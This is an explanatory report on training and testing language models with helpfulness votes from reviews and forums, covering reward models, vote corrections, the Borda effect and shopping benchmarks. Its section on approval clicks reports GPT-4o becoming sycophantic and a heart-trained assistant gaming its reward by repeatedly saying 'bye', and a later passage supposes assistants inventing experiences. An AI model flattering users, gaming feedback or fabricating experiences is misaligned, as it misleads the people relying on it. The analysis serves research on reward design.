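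Weighting can't correct votes when voters judged something other than what the researcher wants to measure. All 40 voters on a Canon camera review that Liu and colleagues criticised had marked it helpful, perhaps because it explained how to fix the lens. Weighting those votes by exposure, group or viewpoint wouldn't show whether the review helps people choose a camera, because any weighted average of 40 helpful votes is still 100%.

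## Training language models on votes

No one seems to have published work on training an AI assistant on helpful votes from product reviews. Researchers have trained other models on these votes, such as those in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pre-trained Language Models in Predicting the Helpfulness*, but these models predict how helpful readers will find a review and don't write text. A company could have trained an assistant on these votes privately, since most leading developers keep their preference data secret.

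A few projects have come close to training language models on readers' votes, but none of them used the votes. Lin and Ma (2024), in *Generating Attractive and Authentic Copywriting from Customer Reviews*, trained a model to turn Yelp restaurant reviews into advertising copy and rewarded it for attractive sentences, using GPT-3.5 to determine which sentences were attractive. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models to write Amazon reviews for particular users, with other people's reviews or machine-written ones as the rejected texts. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) trained a model to reply to customers' reviews, with human-written replies as the preferred texts.

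The closest evidence comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, whose votes developers have used for years. Forum votes suit the purpose better than review votes. Several people answer the same question, so two answers make a natural pair, whereas a product review answers no particular question. Forums have also kept their down-votes, and on Stack Exchange the asker can mark one answer as accepted. However, shoppers often have money at stake when they read a review, and most forum voters don't. Forums and shops both display vote totals and sort by them, so position bias and social influence affect both.

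### Votes as preparation for better labels

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used votes to try to reduce the number of expensive human labels needed to train a reward model. They first trained the model on millions of pairs from the web, then on a few hundred or a few thousand more carefully judged pairs from the task they cared about.

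About 70% of the web pairs came from Stack Exchange. Each answer got a score:

score = log₂(1 + up-votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with three up-votes scored 2, and one with seven scored 3. Acceptance added a point, so an accepted answer with three up-votes tied with an unaccepted one with seven. Answers with more down-votes than up-votes scored −1. The researchers paired answers that had different scores, which produced 5.8 million training pairs. They made another 1.1 million pairs from Reddit, where they treated the comment with more up-votes as better, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia, where they treated the text an editor had restored after suspected vandalism as better. They didn't correct the forum votes for age or position, so an answer could win just because it was posted early.

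Training on the web pairs first still helped. The researchers tested it on judging summaries, choosing sensible endings for short passages and answering questions about ethics. With 500 pairs from the final task, models with more than about a billion parameters did significantly better than without the web pairs. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs.

The votes worked better when the researchers showed the model one text at a time and asked whether the label "good" or "bad" fitted, instead of asking which of two texts was better. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points with 500 pairs and two with 5,000, even though it discarded part of the information in the votes. Their explanation is that a ranking learned from the web often conflicts with the ranking in the final task, so the model has to unlearn it. An experiment with made-up symbols supported this. Training a model first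 on a slightly scrambled ranking helped it learn the true one, but starting with a badly scrambled ranking was worse than skipping this step.

They also had to train the model to imitate the better text in each pair. Without this step, the prepared models eventually did worse than unprepared ones, perhaps because they had learned superficial features such as length. Models therefore seem to learn a rough distinction between good and bad writing from votes, which is useful if better labels then correct it. However, none of these tests compared answers from an assistant.

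### A rule for comments of different ages

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2022) deals with the advantage of early comments. It has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and law. According to Stanford's description, a comment counts as preferred only if it has the higher score and its author posted it after the other one, or at the same time. (One line of the description gives the order backwards, but the data fields confirm this version.)

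The reasoning follows from the earlier formula, in which votes are proportional to exposure E times q, the chance that a reader casts a favourable vote. Suppose the later comment, L, has had no more readers than the earlier comment, F, and still has more votes:

E_L ≤ E_F and E_L q_L > E_F q_F, so q_L > q_F

The later comment must then have the higher q, apart from chance. This removes the bias caused by time on the page without the need to measure exposure.

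But an older comment hasn't necessarily had more readers. If a late comment gets a few quick votes and moves to the top, far more people may see it than see an older one further down, in which case the first inequality fails. The rule also doesn't remove social influence. Stanford acknowledges that Reddit's scores are public and cites the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, in which one artificial up-vote led to more. The voters are still Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, and the comment they prefer isn't necessarily the more factual one.

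However, the rule discards every pair in which the earlier comment has the higher score, even when that comment is better. In the remaining pairs, the higher-scoring comment is always at least as new as the other, so a model could mistake features of late comments, such as corrections of what others have written, for signs of quality. Researchers could easily apply the same rule to reviews, because shops display their dates, but it would remove many pairs, since early reviews tend to have more votes.

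Chance can still decide which comment wins when the scores are close, such as 3 and 2. Stanford suggests using only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, and no more than five pairs from each post. On the cooking forum, a model trained on this smaller set predicted preferences more accurately, except where the winner's lead was very large. Stanford also warns that a model trained on one forum, such as cooking, does poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars, so what earns votes seems to depend a good deal on the community.

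*Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a public demonstration that trains a Llama 2 model on ranked Stack Exchange answers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the Stanford pairs, and its instructions to an AI judge mention that people also upvote answers for being "interesting and entertaining". *SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's successor to that dataset, adds Stack Exchange and has more than a million pairs.

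Votes aren't the usual source of preference labels. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five widely used open datasets, whose labels come from language models or annotators. In four of the five, an independent reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. The reward model also makes mistakes, but the result suggests that labels collected for training can be noisy too.

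### Softer labels from the two totals

Most training methods record only which text won, so a lead of 101 votes to 9 counts the same as one of 15 to 14. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, short for Vote-based Preference Optimization, use both totals. If the texts have v₁ and v₂ votes, the label becomes

probability that text 1 is preferred = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

With c set to 1, as in their experiments, this is the first text's share of the votes after adding one imaginary vote to each side. The table shows three pairs, with the difference in scores that gives each label under the Bradley–Terry model.

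| Votes | Ordinary label | Softened label | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 14 to 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15 to 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

No finite difference in scores gives a probability of exactly 1, so ordinary training keeps pushing the two texts' scores further apart, even when the texts are almost tied. With the softened label, training stops at a reasonable gap.

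Cho and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. They trained two small models on the Stanford pairs, gave them 805 general instructions, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their answers with those of the same models before this training. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answers given after training, with a typical error of about 1.5 points.

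| Labels used in training | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (winner gets 1) | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| Equally softened (every winner gets 0.7) | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Softened by votes | 57.1% | 55.4% |

For LLaMA, training on ordinary labels made the answers much worse. Softening all the labels equally accounted for most of the recovery, and softening them by votes instead added about three points, which could be partly luck. For Pythia, softening by votes was clearly better than equal softening but hardly better than ordinary labels. Softening by votes therefore looks like a safe choice, but even the best result is only a modest improvement on the starting model.

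The formula treats the totals as if every voter had chosen between the same two texts. On Reddit, many of the 101 voters may never have seen the comment that got nine. The invented reviews from earlier have 120 and 18 helpful votes, so their label would be 121/140, or 0.86 in favour of review A, even though B's readers were three times as likely as A's to vote their review helpful. Softening the label adds doubt when the totals are close, but not when one text has a wide lead because more people saw it.

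A Reddit comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes, plus one. A comment with 60 up-votes and 50 down-votes therefore has the same score as one with 10 up-votes and no down-votes. The score doesn't show how many people voted or distinguish a comment that divided its readers from one that few people noticed.

Popularity can also reward the wrong qualities. A Reddit user asked why shower water feels hotter or colder on the head than on the body. One reply, which said that nerves are spread unevenly and suggested looking up "human homunculus", scored 21. Another, which explained how wet hair slows the change in temperature, scored 9. Cho and colleagues regard the more popular reply as engaging but less clear, yet the softened label still gives it 0.69, against 0.31 for the other. In the Stanford data, replies that won by a wide margin were also longer on average than those that won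 narrowly, and the models trained on softened labels wrote longer answers.

### Stories that Reddit liked

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) combined several corrections and then checked the result with people who hadn't voted. Their data come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a shared idea. They kept stories with at least ten up-votes, dropped pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%, and required the winner to be the story posted later. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

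To see whether the corrections mattered, the researchers trained small reward models on larger, less filtered sets. A model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about time levelled off at 65% accuracy. One trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but without length balancing reached 70%, and it usually preferred the longer story. Training on the fully corrected data gave better results with far fewer pairs, and the best model trained on that data, which was also larger, reached 78%.

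This is good evidence that uncorrected votes teach a model to favour length. It is weaker evidence that the corrected votes represent what readers want. The test pairs went through the same corrections as the training pairs, so the model should do well on them either way.

The study of new readers avoids this problem. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model was used to select the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared them, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story with the higher score 57% of the time and the one with the lower score 41% of the time. That is probably better than chance, but a good reward model should do best on these pairs, because they are the extremes of 64 stories. The stories may have been too alike for anyone to have strong preferences. Reddit voters may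 also favour things that other readers care less about. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the original pairs, the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or edgy humour.

Researchers still use these votes. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses LitBench to train and test reward models. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a reward model trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users would upvote.

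### Approval clicks in chatbots

Developers of assistants can also collect votes on the assistant's own answers, which avoids the gap between forum posts and conversations. OpenAI did this for its late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

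According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it.

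The case shows the risk of checking a model with the same kind of signal that trained it. If people click on flattery, a trial that counts clicks will make a flattering model look like an improvement. The case doesn't show how much of the damage the clicks caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a test of the clicks alone.

A study at Meta comes closer to isolating the effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's messages would get a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of an assistant to optimize for this prediction, helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on the prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

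| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons. As the weight on hearts increased, the assistant became more cheerful and less helpful by the annotators' standard. It also learned to say goodbye. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart. At the highest weight, the assistant sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

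The hearts had the same weakness as a helpful button without a "not helpful" button. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, and the training data treated all the others as failures. The reward model therefore learned to predict clicks, which depend partly on the moment and the user's mood. Han and colleagues also found it poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

Review votes should reward personal flattery less than chatbot ratings do. A chatbot user rates an answer to their own message, so an assistant can get a better rating by praising them or their idea. A reviewer doesn't know who will read the review, so they can't flatter the reader in this way. The nearest equivalent is agreeing with the majority. Reviews whose ratings are close to the product's average tend to have higher helpfulness ratios, so a model trained on those ratios might learn to repeat the majority's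 opinion, whatever the user thinks.

### How one score combines different people

Even honest, well-informed voters want different things, and a reward model has to combine their preferences into one score per text. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how it does so. They call anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the training data "hidden context", for example a person's income or reason for asking. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training with the Bradley–Terry model ranks texts by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda:

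Borda count of a text = average share of people who prefer it to each of the other texts

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a model that can give any text any score. Real vote data depart from these assumptions, especially because popular posts and products supply most of the pairs, but the rule still explains what kind of information is lost.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is a small nuisance to 80% of users (a value of −1) and very useful to the other 20% (+10), compared with an answer that leaves it out (0). The average value of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or +1.2. But 80% of comparisons favor the answer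 without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The result would be the same if the grant information were worth +1,000 to the other 20%, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

The majority doesn't always win under this rule. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z with 60% of the votes. Y gets only 40% against X, but everyone prefers it to Z, so its average is 70% and the reward model ranks it first. Without Z in the data, X would come first. How well a minority does can therefore depend on which other answers the developers happened to include.

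The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every text. That is unlikely for the two book reviews in the earlier example, which suited different readers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. The Borda rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as strategic voters on review sites may already do.

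Their partial remedy is to predict a range of scores for each text instead of a single score. They tried it on a dataset in which half the labels rewarded helpful answers and the other half harmless ones, with nothing in the data to show the model which was which. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and only 53% for both together. Developers can use a drop like this to detect that something hidden divides the people who made the labels. Vote totals are much less suitable for this check, because a label based on the larger total has already combined all the votes into one judgment.

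### From a good review to a good answer

If a developer corrected review votes as well as possible, trained a reward model on them and used it to train a shopping assistant, some of what the assistant learned would be useful. Voters tend to favour reviews that give reasons for their opinions, so the assistant would probably learn to explain its recommendations and go into detail.

An assistant trained on votes could also learn to invent experiences. In the well-voted stockpot review mentioned earlier, the reviewer wrote that the pot still looked new after almost a year. An assistant has never owned a pot, but if such sentences earn high scores, training will make it more likely to write them. A reward model that reads only the text can't check whether the year of cooking took place. Lin and Ma found that rewarding attractive copy alone could make it less faithful to the original review, so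 they added a separate reward for statements that followed from the review. A developer using votes would need something similar.

The biggest omission from the training data would be the user's question. Reviewers write about a product and decide for themselves what to cover. Someone who asks an assistant whether a kettle switches itself off wants a yes or no, and perhaps the source. Votes on a 400-word review of the kettle don't show whether that short answer is better, because no voter had to choose between the two.

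Review votes also provide no examples of asking what the user needs, considering an earlier message, admitting that information isn't available or refusing a dangerous request. Forum votes cover some of this because forum answers respond to questions. But models trained on one forum did poorly on unrelated ones, and product reviews probably differ from conversations more than those forums differ from each other.

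Askell and colleagues' method would be the most promising way to use review votes, since comparisons of real assistant answers would correct whatever the votes got wrong. A developer could test it cheaply by training two reward models on the same few hundred comparisons, after first training one of them on review votes. If that model did worse than the other, well-voted reviews and good answers would probably be too different for training on one to help much with judging the other.

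## Testing language models against votes

Developers also use preference labels to test models. In a typical test, the model picks the more helpful of two reviews, and its score is the share of its choices that match the labels. If the labels come from vote totals, some of them will be wrong, and the correct choice on a mislabeled pair will count as an error.

### What a score against votes means

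Let a be the share of pairs on which the model picks the review that most readers would find more helpful, and let p be the share on which the label does. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right. It also scores when both are wrong, because there are only two options. If the model is no more likely to make a mistake on a wrongly labelled pair than on any other, then

measured accuracy = a × p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

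If the votes are right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with them 74% of the time (0.72 + 0.02), and a perfect model agrees with them 80% of the time.

| Labels that match readers (p) | Score if the model is right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| 55% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

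The bottom row uses the figure from the study of camera reviews by Liu, Cao and colleagues, in which helpfulness ratios ordered 55% of pairs the same way as the annotators. With labels that poor, a perfect model scores only one percentage point higher than one that is wrong 10% of the time. Distinguishing the two models takes nearly 40 times as many test pairs as it would with p = 0.8.

Someone who knows p can work backwards from the score:

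a = (measured accuracy + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

The answer depends heavily on p. A score of 74% means the model is right 90% of the time if p is 0.8, but 98% of the time if p is 0.75. If p is 0.7, the formula gives 110%, which is impossible. In that case, either the estimate of p is too low or some of the model's errors match errors in the labels.

Shared mistakes are likely when a model has trained on votes, because it can learn whatever made the labels wrong. Let r be the share of correctly labelled pairs on which the model agrees with the label, and w the share of wrongly labelled pairs on which it does. Then

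measured accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Suppose p is 0.8 and many of the wrong labels favour long reviews only because more people read them. A model that has learned to prefer long reviews might have r = 0.95 and w = 0.6. It would score 0.76 + 0.12, or 88%, eight points more than a perfect model. But it would agree with readers on only 84% of pairs, fewer than the model that scored 74%.

If mistakes in the labels are independent, no model can score higher than p, the share of labels that match readers' preferences. The best reward model in *LitBench* scored 78% on labels from Reddit votes, so either at least 78% of those labels matched readers' preferences or the model had learned some of the voters' biases. The second explanation looks more likely because new readers agreed with the model only 57% of the time, though they were judging different stories.

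### Shopping MMLU and ShopBench

*Shopping MMLU* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024), Amazon's own test of shopping knowledge, draws on data that include votes. It has 20,799 questions in 57 tasks, such as explaining a product category or predicting a shopper's next search. More than 500 teams entered the Amazon KDD Cup 2024, a competition based on the test, which was called ShopBench there.

The sources for *Shopping MMLU* include a public collection of Amazon reviews with each review's upvotes, and one group of tasks covers reviews and customers' questions. A helpfulness task would be easy to make from these data, but the benchmark may not include one. *LLaSA* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents the system that came third in the competition, describes the 96 sample questions that the organisers released from 18 of the tasks. None of the task types it lists involves choosing the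 more helpful review. The closest is rating a comment by its sentiment. The samples leave out 39 tasks, so anyone citing the benchmark as a test against votes would need to check the individual tasks first.

The main published scores would barely reflect performance on such a task, because the section on user behaviour averages 15 tasks with equal weight. A model that improved by 30 points on one task would raise its average for the section by only two points. Jin and colleagues inspected every question by hand, which can catch a badly formed question but wouldn't show that one review had more votes because more people saw it.

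### A review-ranking test that ignores the votes

In *ResLPO*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test specifically for ranking reviews. It uses 324,712 reviews of 5,467 beauty, fashion, baby and software products from Amazon Reviews 2023. That collection includes helpful votes, but the test's labels don't use them. Instead, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each review from 1 to 10, to one decimal place.

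Gemini's instructions listed relevance, quality, usefulness, rich content and objectivity as criteria, along with word counts. A review needed at least 15 words to count as good, and Gemini was to avoid giving high scores to reviews of six words or fewer. Reviews that covered more aspects of a product were to score higher. These instructions build a preference for length into the correct answers, whereas researchers using votes have to work out how much of the advantage of long reviews comes from attention.

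To check the labels, three annotators ranked about 1,000 reviews in lists of up to 50. The rank correlations with Gemini's order imply that the annotators and Gemini ordered roughly 85% to 88% of pairs the same way. In a separate check, people agreed with Gemini on more than 90% of 2,000 pairs of reviews of the same product.

This is far better than the 55% for votes on camera reviews, but the checks were easier to pass. The annotators added up marks for quality, relevance, emotion and clarity instead of simply choosing the review they found more helpful, so they were partly applying the same criteria as Gemini. In the ranking task, they broke ties in favour of the review that made the product more appealing and reflected better on the brand, which would count against an accurate warning. Random pairs also include many easy ones, such as a detailed review against "Too bad!". Near the top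 of a list, differences can be tiny. Gemini gave three long reviews of the same electric toothbrush 9.9, 9.82 and 9.8.

The ranking method that Jiang and colleagues tested has two stages. A language model scores each review separately, and a small network then looks at all the reviews of the product together and adjusts the scores:

final score = separate score + α × adjustment

The network learns α, the weight of the adjustment, during training. The table shows the results on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and mistakes near the top lower the score the most.

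| Method | Lists of 10 reviews | Lists of 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| Separate scores only | 0.918 | 0.801 |
| Separate scores with adjustment | 0.931 | 0.809 |

The adjustment helps a little. It is mainly meant to move down a review that repeats what others have already covered, but the test can't show whether it does this. Gemini saw only one review at a time, so its scores don't reflect repetition between reviews. The small gain must come from something else, such as more consistent scoring.

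The language model also learned from Gemini's scores before being tested on them, so a high result shows that it imitates Gemini well, including any excessive preference for length. The study doesn't include a ranking by word count alone, which would have been a useful comparison. It also doesn't compare Gemini's scores with the helpful votes, which would have been an easy way to measure how far the two standards differ.

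A model trained only on beauty reviews ranked fashion reviews almost as well as one trained on fashion reviews (0.947 against 0.953). Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method learned general signs of a useful review. But it could equally have learned Gemini's instructions, which were the same for every category.

### Experts, planted defects and AI judges

Other recent shopping tests evaluate products or an assistant's answers instead of reviews. For *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), 35 experts helped prepare 145 shopping questions, with lists of suitable products and requirements for a good answer. For example, a rice cooker for a family of three or four should hold about three litres. The main score combines the share of an assistant's recommendations that are on the list with the share of the list that it finds. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, scored 18%,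 and human experts scored 30%. On 48 questions with a hidden danger, the experts responded safely 77% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2.

Unlike a vote total, this standard starts from a shopper's question and gives a reason for each requirement. But it has only 48 safety questions, so a score of 35% has a typical error of about seven points. Tou and colleagues also removed questions that most of the tested systems had answered correctly, so AI systems score lower than they would on ordinary shopping questions. Fewer than 40% of the products that experts recommended were on the approved lists. The lists may leave out suitable products, or the requirements may be hard for anyone to check.

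An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks the answers. It agreed with people 75.6% to 94.5% of the time, depending on what it was judging. The scores also depend on the judge, as GPT-5's recommendations met 49% of the requirements when Gemini judged them but 37% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. The three assistants in this comparison finished in the same order whichever model judged them, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their scores.

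Researchers can be more certain of the right answer if they create the mistakes themselves. In *PACESHOP*, Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 4,525 answers for invented shoppers. They made four faulty versions of each by adding one to four defects, such as recommending a brand that the shopper avoids. The resulting 22,625 answers test AI judges rather than shopping assistants.

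Seven AI models did fairly well at telling good answers from faulty ones, with about 74% accuracy when both kinds counted equally. They did much worse when an answer's only fault was that it didn't suit the shopper. They identified this problem 12% to 20% of the time with general instructions, and 32% of the time when told to name each defect and its location. Vote totals have a similar limitation, since they don't show which readers a review suits.

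The labels record where the researchers planted defects, but the original answers may already have contained others. An answer counted as good if it passed automatic checks of features such as format and references. Judges using the more detailed instructions reported defects in 47% of these good answers, and some of those reports may have been correct. The planted defects may also differ from the mistakes real assistants make. Only 129 of the 4,460 product records include material from reviews, so the test provides little evidence of how well an assistant uses reviews.

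A third approach relies on agreement between AI judges. *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) introduced ShopRank-Bench, a set of 10,511 pairs of products that a commercial search engine returned for real searches. Three AI models judged each pair twice, once in each order. If a model changed its choice when the order changed, its judgment counted as a tie. This removes much of the position bias that affects votes. Always choosing the product with the longer description gives the right answer only 53.3% of the time.

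However, the three AI judges agreed only weakly on much of this data. All three chose the same product in only 1,843 pairs. In another 4,223 pairs, or 40% of the test, one judge chose a product and the other two called it a tie. Every system that Xue and colleagues tested scored 20 to 26 points lower on those pairs than on the unanimous ones. No people checked the labels, although a fourth AI model agreed with 43 of 45 sampled labels.

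Two of the three judges also labelled the data that trained Xue and colleagues' own ranking models, which could inflate those models' scores through shared mistakes. Excluding the unanimous pairs, their largest model beat a rival by 5.2 points on pairs where only those two judges chose, and by 2.9 points where the third judge also chose. Shared mistakes would produce a larger lead on the first set, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

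Votes have one advantage over the labels in all four tests, because many voters were shoppers making a real purchase and none of the labelers were. But the labelers, both people and models, had clearer instructions and judged everything they were asked to, so differences in exposure don't affect the results. Expert requirements are a better standard than votes for testing an assistant's recommendations, because they apply to the answer itself. Votes are more useful for comparing reviews, provided that researchers report enough for others to interpret the score.

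### What to report with a vote-based score

A report should give the minimum number of votes, the lead one review needed over the other, the treatment of ties and reviews without votes, and the share of the data that remained. Scores from tests with different thresholds aren't comparable, because reviews with a large difference in votes may be easier to tell apart. Reporting accuracy separately for narrow and wide leads would show whether they are. ShopRank-Bench similarly reports accuracy separately for different levels of agreement.

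Both reviews in a pair should be of the same product. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising which product is more popular. The test should also limit how many pairs each product supplies, and the report should state how many products the pairs come from. Thousands of pairs from one bestseller reuse the same few reviews, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of pairs from many products. Xue and colleagues had a similar problem because their 10,511 pairs came from only 2,991 searches, so they calculated their margins of error from whole searches rather than individual pairs.

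The test reviews should be newer than the training reviews, but old enough to have had time to collect votes. A split by date shows whether the model still works as products and language change, which a random split can hide. Ideally, the test reviews would also be newer than everything else the model was trained on, including web text. Amazon Reviews 2023 ends in September 2023, so a current model may already have been trained on many of its reviews, perhaps with their vote totals.

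Every report of a language model's accuracy should include the score from always choosing the longer review. On the *LitBench* pairs before length balancing, for example, always choosing the longer text would have scored 65%. A language model that scored 70% on those pairs might have learned little more than a preference for longer text, so its accuracy on pairs of similar length would be more informative. The same kind of check works for a review's age and star rating.

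Finally, several people who haven't seen the votes should judge each pair in a random sample of the test pairs, so that one person's taste doesn't decide the result. They need to know what purpose the reviews should serve. If they judge 400 pairs and agree with 80% of the vote labels, the margin of error on that figure is about four percentage points either way. By the earlier formula, a model that scored 74% against the votes would then have a true accuracy between 85% and 96%.

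A better calculation uses the same 400 pairs to compare the model's choices directly with people's. It would give a result such as 90%, with a margin of error of three points, without assuming that mistakes are independent. Researchers can also check the 80 or so pairs on which people rejected the vote label. If a model that agrees with people 90% of the time overall matches the vote label on many more than eight of those pairs, it has probably learned some of the votes' biases.
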